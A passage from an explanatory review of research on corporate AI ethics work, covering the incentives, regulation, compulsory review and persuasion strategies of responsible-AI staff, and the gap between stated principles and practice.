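A bonus for cancelling a product has some merit, since ethics workers found it very hard to recommend leaving AI out. A bonus for reducing bias would be harder to run, because somebody would have to measure the bias, and a team that started with a badly biased model could earn the bonus most easily.

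Ali warned that her own favourite remedy, compulsory review, can turn into box-checking. A product team might tick off the steps it was willing to take and ignore those that required hard thought about the product. She considered this a particular danger in such a young field.

Another difficulty is that only senior executives can give an ethics team authority or change what product teams are rewarded for, so her advice depended on the people who had so far shown little interest in it.

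### The joint case for regulation

In a policy brief, Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila looked to governments for that missing pressure. Stanford HAI published the brief on 7 December 2023, and Al Jazeera reported on it the next day. The four made its proposals jointly, and Smart worked for one of the companies that new rules would affect.

Ali and colleagues argued that regulation would give company leaders a reason to take responsible AI seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties, as ethics workers had consistently told them. Legal standards would also help these workers with decisions they currently make alone, such as how to ensure that an algorithm promotes content from different demographic groups equitably. Widely accepted standards might make it easier to tell a company not to use AI for a particular purpose at all. The brief also recommended making ethics work compulsory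 early in a project, which Ali had already proposed in June.

The authors then described how regulation could make matters worse. Their first example was a uniform rule requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users. This information would make it easier for a company to compare how well it serves different groups, but the rule would also require companies to hold more sensitive data about all their users.

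In interviews for *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), staff on some ethics teams described using language, region or postcode as a rough substitute for demographic data. One social media company instead tried to reduce the differences between individual users' experiences, hoping that differences between groups would shrink as well. Neither method fully replaces demographic data, because a postcode is a poor guide to any one person's background, and an average across all users can improve while a small group sees no benefit.

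Ali and colleagues also warned against official toolkits and numerical thresholds for fairness. They argued that a single measure may not suit every use of AI, and that fixing one in law could "flatten nuance" and even cause new harm. This warning is in tension with their call for legal standards, since engineers had been asking ethics workers for such a number. A law could require a company to justify its choice of threshold and name the person responsible for it. That would let thresholds vary with context, but it would also create more paperwork, and the brief includes no measure to stop product teams from treating it as a formality.

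The brief's other main proposal was that companies and governments strengthen protections for whistleblowers, so that ethics workers could speak up without fear of retaliation. California has since enacted a limited version. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. Under the Act, "catastrophic" means harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These provisions would not normally protect an employee who reported that an identity check failed more often for one ethnic group, which is the kind of problem Ali's interviewees mostly dealt with.

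### What compulsory review achieves

Ahlawat and colleagues examined how the sort of review that Ali favoured had affected products at companies that had adopted it. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics, or had done so within the previous three years, at eight technology companies. Five of the companies sold mainly to other businesses and three ran social media platforms. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, too early to show whether anything changed after Ali's paper.

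Their account of compulsory review is fairly encouraging. Review was optional at first, and ethics staff had to chase product teams to take part. Once senior leaders required it, teams came to expect it alongside their privacy, accessibility and security checks, and had to think about possible harms in advance. Participants said senior leaders studied the paperwork closely and sometimes suspected a team of picking its most flattering data.

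Even so, a formal process did not settle who made the decisions. One applied scientist, whose company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, recalled joining a high-priority project with three months to go and being told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". Ethics staff generally had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measurement seldom gets in a product team's way, but a fix may take up the team's time or require it to drop a feature.

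Many participants did not want to make the final decision. They saw their job as supplying a sound analysis, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. Some had perhaps adapted to having little power, but several seemed to sincerely hold this view. This complicates Ali's proposal to give ethics teams authority over releases. The proposal could still work if the authority went to a committee or a senior executive who had to act on the ethics team's analysis. That arrangement may suit such staff better than a personal veto.

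The study's title plays on "minimum viable product", the simplest releasable version of a product. Ethics staff got results when they could present a problem as a legal risk or a product defect, but other problems rarely got attention. In Ali's study, Kate won engineers over by talking about quality instead of fairness. Ahlawat and colleagues accept that this works, but show that a whole profession relying on it will end up with a narrow idea of ethics.

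Their interviews also show how easily a company can withdraw its support. Several participants lost their jobs in layoffs, some after speaking to the researchers, and one said that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Authority that exists only in company policy would disappear along with the team, which is a good reason to want legal requirements as well, though the history of privacy regulation suggests caution. Ahlawat and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ari Waldman's research on corporate privacy staff, an older profession with more law behind it. Waldman found that companies concentrated on documents and procedures, which left consumers with weak protection.

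Deng and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their review of 161 studies. They report that staff know more about responsible AI than they used to, that the work has become more routine, and that companies use toolkits and guidelines more, but that training and organisational support remain poor. They advise policymakers to write rules that companies can realistically carry out, and to hold companies to "substantive accountability" rather than procedural compliance. They also suggest making use of the expectation of regulation, which can encourage companies to build capacity before a law takes effect.

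### Persuasion after the rules arrive

Ali had said that rules would free ethics workers from having to convince people. Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, in *RAI Advocacy* (2025), found that advocates of responsible AI still had to do a good deal of convincing. They interviewed 22 people who described themselves as such advocates. Sixteen worked at the same large technology company as two of the researchers, which made it easier to talk frankly about colleagues and managers. Only eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions. Another six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, and the rest raised the subject when it was relevant to their ordinary work.

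Their companies' policies on responsible AI helped. One advocate described a review committee that could stop a team from releasing a product that fell below a minimum standard. But a policy can only set out what a system must achieve, and someone still has to work out what that means for a particular product. One advocate found that sending teams to company-wide guidance produced more questions than answers, and sometimes preferred to spend an afternoon writing a page for a specific team. Another compared a policy to a hammer, which works best with a light tap to start the nail.

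Duran and colleagues identified 14 strategies of this kind. One advocate got executives' attention with a table of 50 responsible AI tasks, every one marked red. Others avoided the term "responsible AI" once it had begun to irritate people. The study relies only on the advocates' own accounts, so it shows that they use these methods but not how well the methods work.

The interviews also support Ali's finding about the strain of the work. Advocates described repeated refusals as personally wounding, and some had begun to save their energy for colleagues who already cared. One had prepared a business case about what customers wanted, but an executive kept treating it as an accusation of racism. Duran and colleagues concluded that companies should recognise and reward advocacy as part of people's jobs, and eventually make it unnecessary by teaching product teams to handle the risks themselves.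 They conducted the interviews when the political climate in the United States favoured responsible AI, and they caution that advocacy may be different in a less favourable climate.

Most research of this kind relies on people who care about responsible AI, but Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who do not in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*. They do not cite Ali's paper, but their work is directly relevant to her worry about box-checking. Between April and November 2023, they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI processes. Its governance team had written templates and training modules and coached staff to use them.

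The data scientists mostly ignored all this. One skipped the section on fairness in a design template and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, said the project had none. This is stronger evidence than an interview, because the researchers could see what people did. But it comes from a single organisation and is not a clean test of compulsory review, since one developer said she would use the templates only if someone made her.

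Nahar and colleagues then tried to make such people think harder by building a system that uses a language model to write short stories about severe and surprising harm from the product a person is working on. In their example, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift breaks down with a disabled employee inside. The researchers tested these "sticky stories", as they call them, on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no strong commitment to responsible AI.

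Each participant first listed possible harms from their own project without help. They then did a similar task after seeing either sticky stories or plainer ones of about the same length. Participants who saw the plain stories spent an average of 7.5 minutes on the first task and 8.3 on the second. Those who saw sticky stories spent an average of 5.4 minutes on the first and 16.6 on the second. They also added an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 in the plain-story group.

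The difference is large for such a small experiment, but longer and more varied lists of harms do not make a product safer. Participants also spoke their thoughts aloud to a researcher, which may have made them more diligent than they would be at work. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later. The six who had seen sticky stories reported changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had acted on the session were probably more likely to reply. The stories could make a compulsory review less of a formality, but they would not help an engineer who has recognised a problem and has no time to fix it before launch.

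### Doubts about the "gap"

Ali and the researchers who followed her mostly describe a gap between what companies promise and what their staff do. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, think this account is incomplete. They cite Ali's work on ethics entrepreneurs as part of a body of research on commercial technology companies, where profit and weak authority can plausibly explain why principles go unused. They asked what happens when everyone involved is committed to a good cause.

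They chose to study AI systems meant to combat human trafficking. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design or oversee such systems, including police officers, researchers, technology developers and members of civil society groups. All of them wanted to prevent exploitation, but they disagreed about what acting responsibly required. For example, someone building a case for prosecution wants evidence, while someone supporting survivors worries first about the survivors' safety.

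Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that many ethical choices in this field look like technical ones. For example, a developer has to decide which features of an online advertisement should count as signs of trafficking. Some features developers have used also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work, and proposed signs of forced labour appear in ordinary job advertisements aimed at migrants. Choosing the wrong features can put innocent people under surveillance. A developer who sees the choice as purely technical may not think to consult anyone about ethics.

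The study deals with a different field from Ali's, and few of its participants resemble her interviewees, so it does not contradict her findings. But it suggests a limit to her remedies, because authority and incentives help once somebody has recognised an ethical problem but do little about one that the whole team regards as technical. Do-Ngoc and Carmel want institutions to create regular ways for the people a system affects to contribute their knowledge to its design. Ali's 2023 proposals concentrate on relations between ethics workers, product teams and executives, and give affected people no comparable role.
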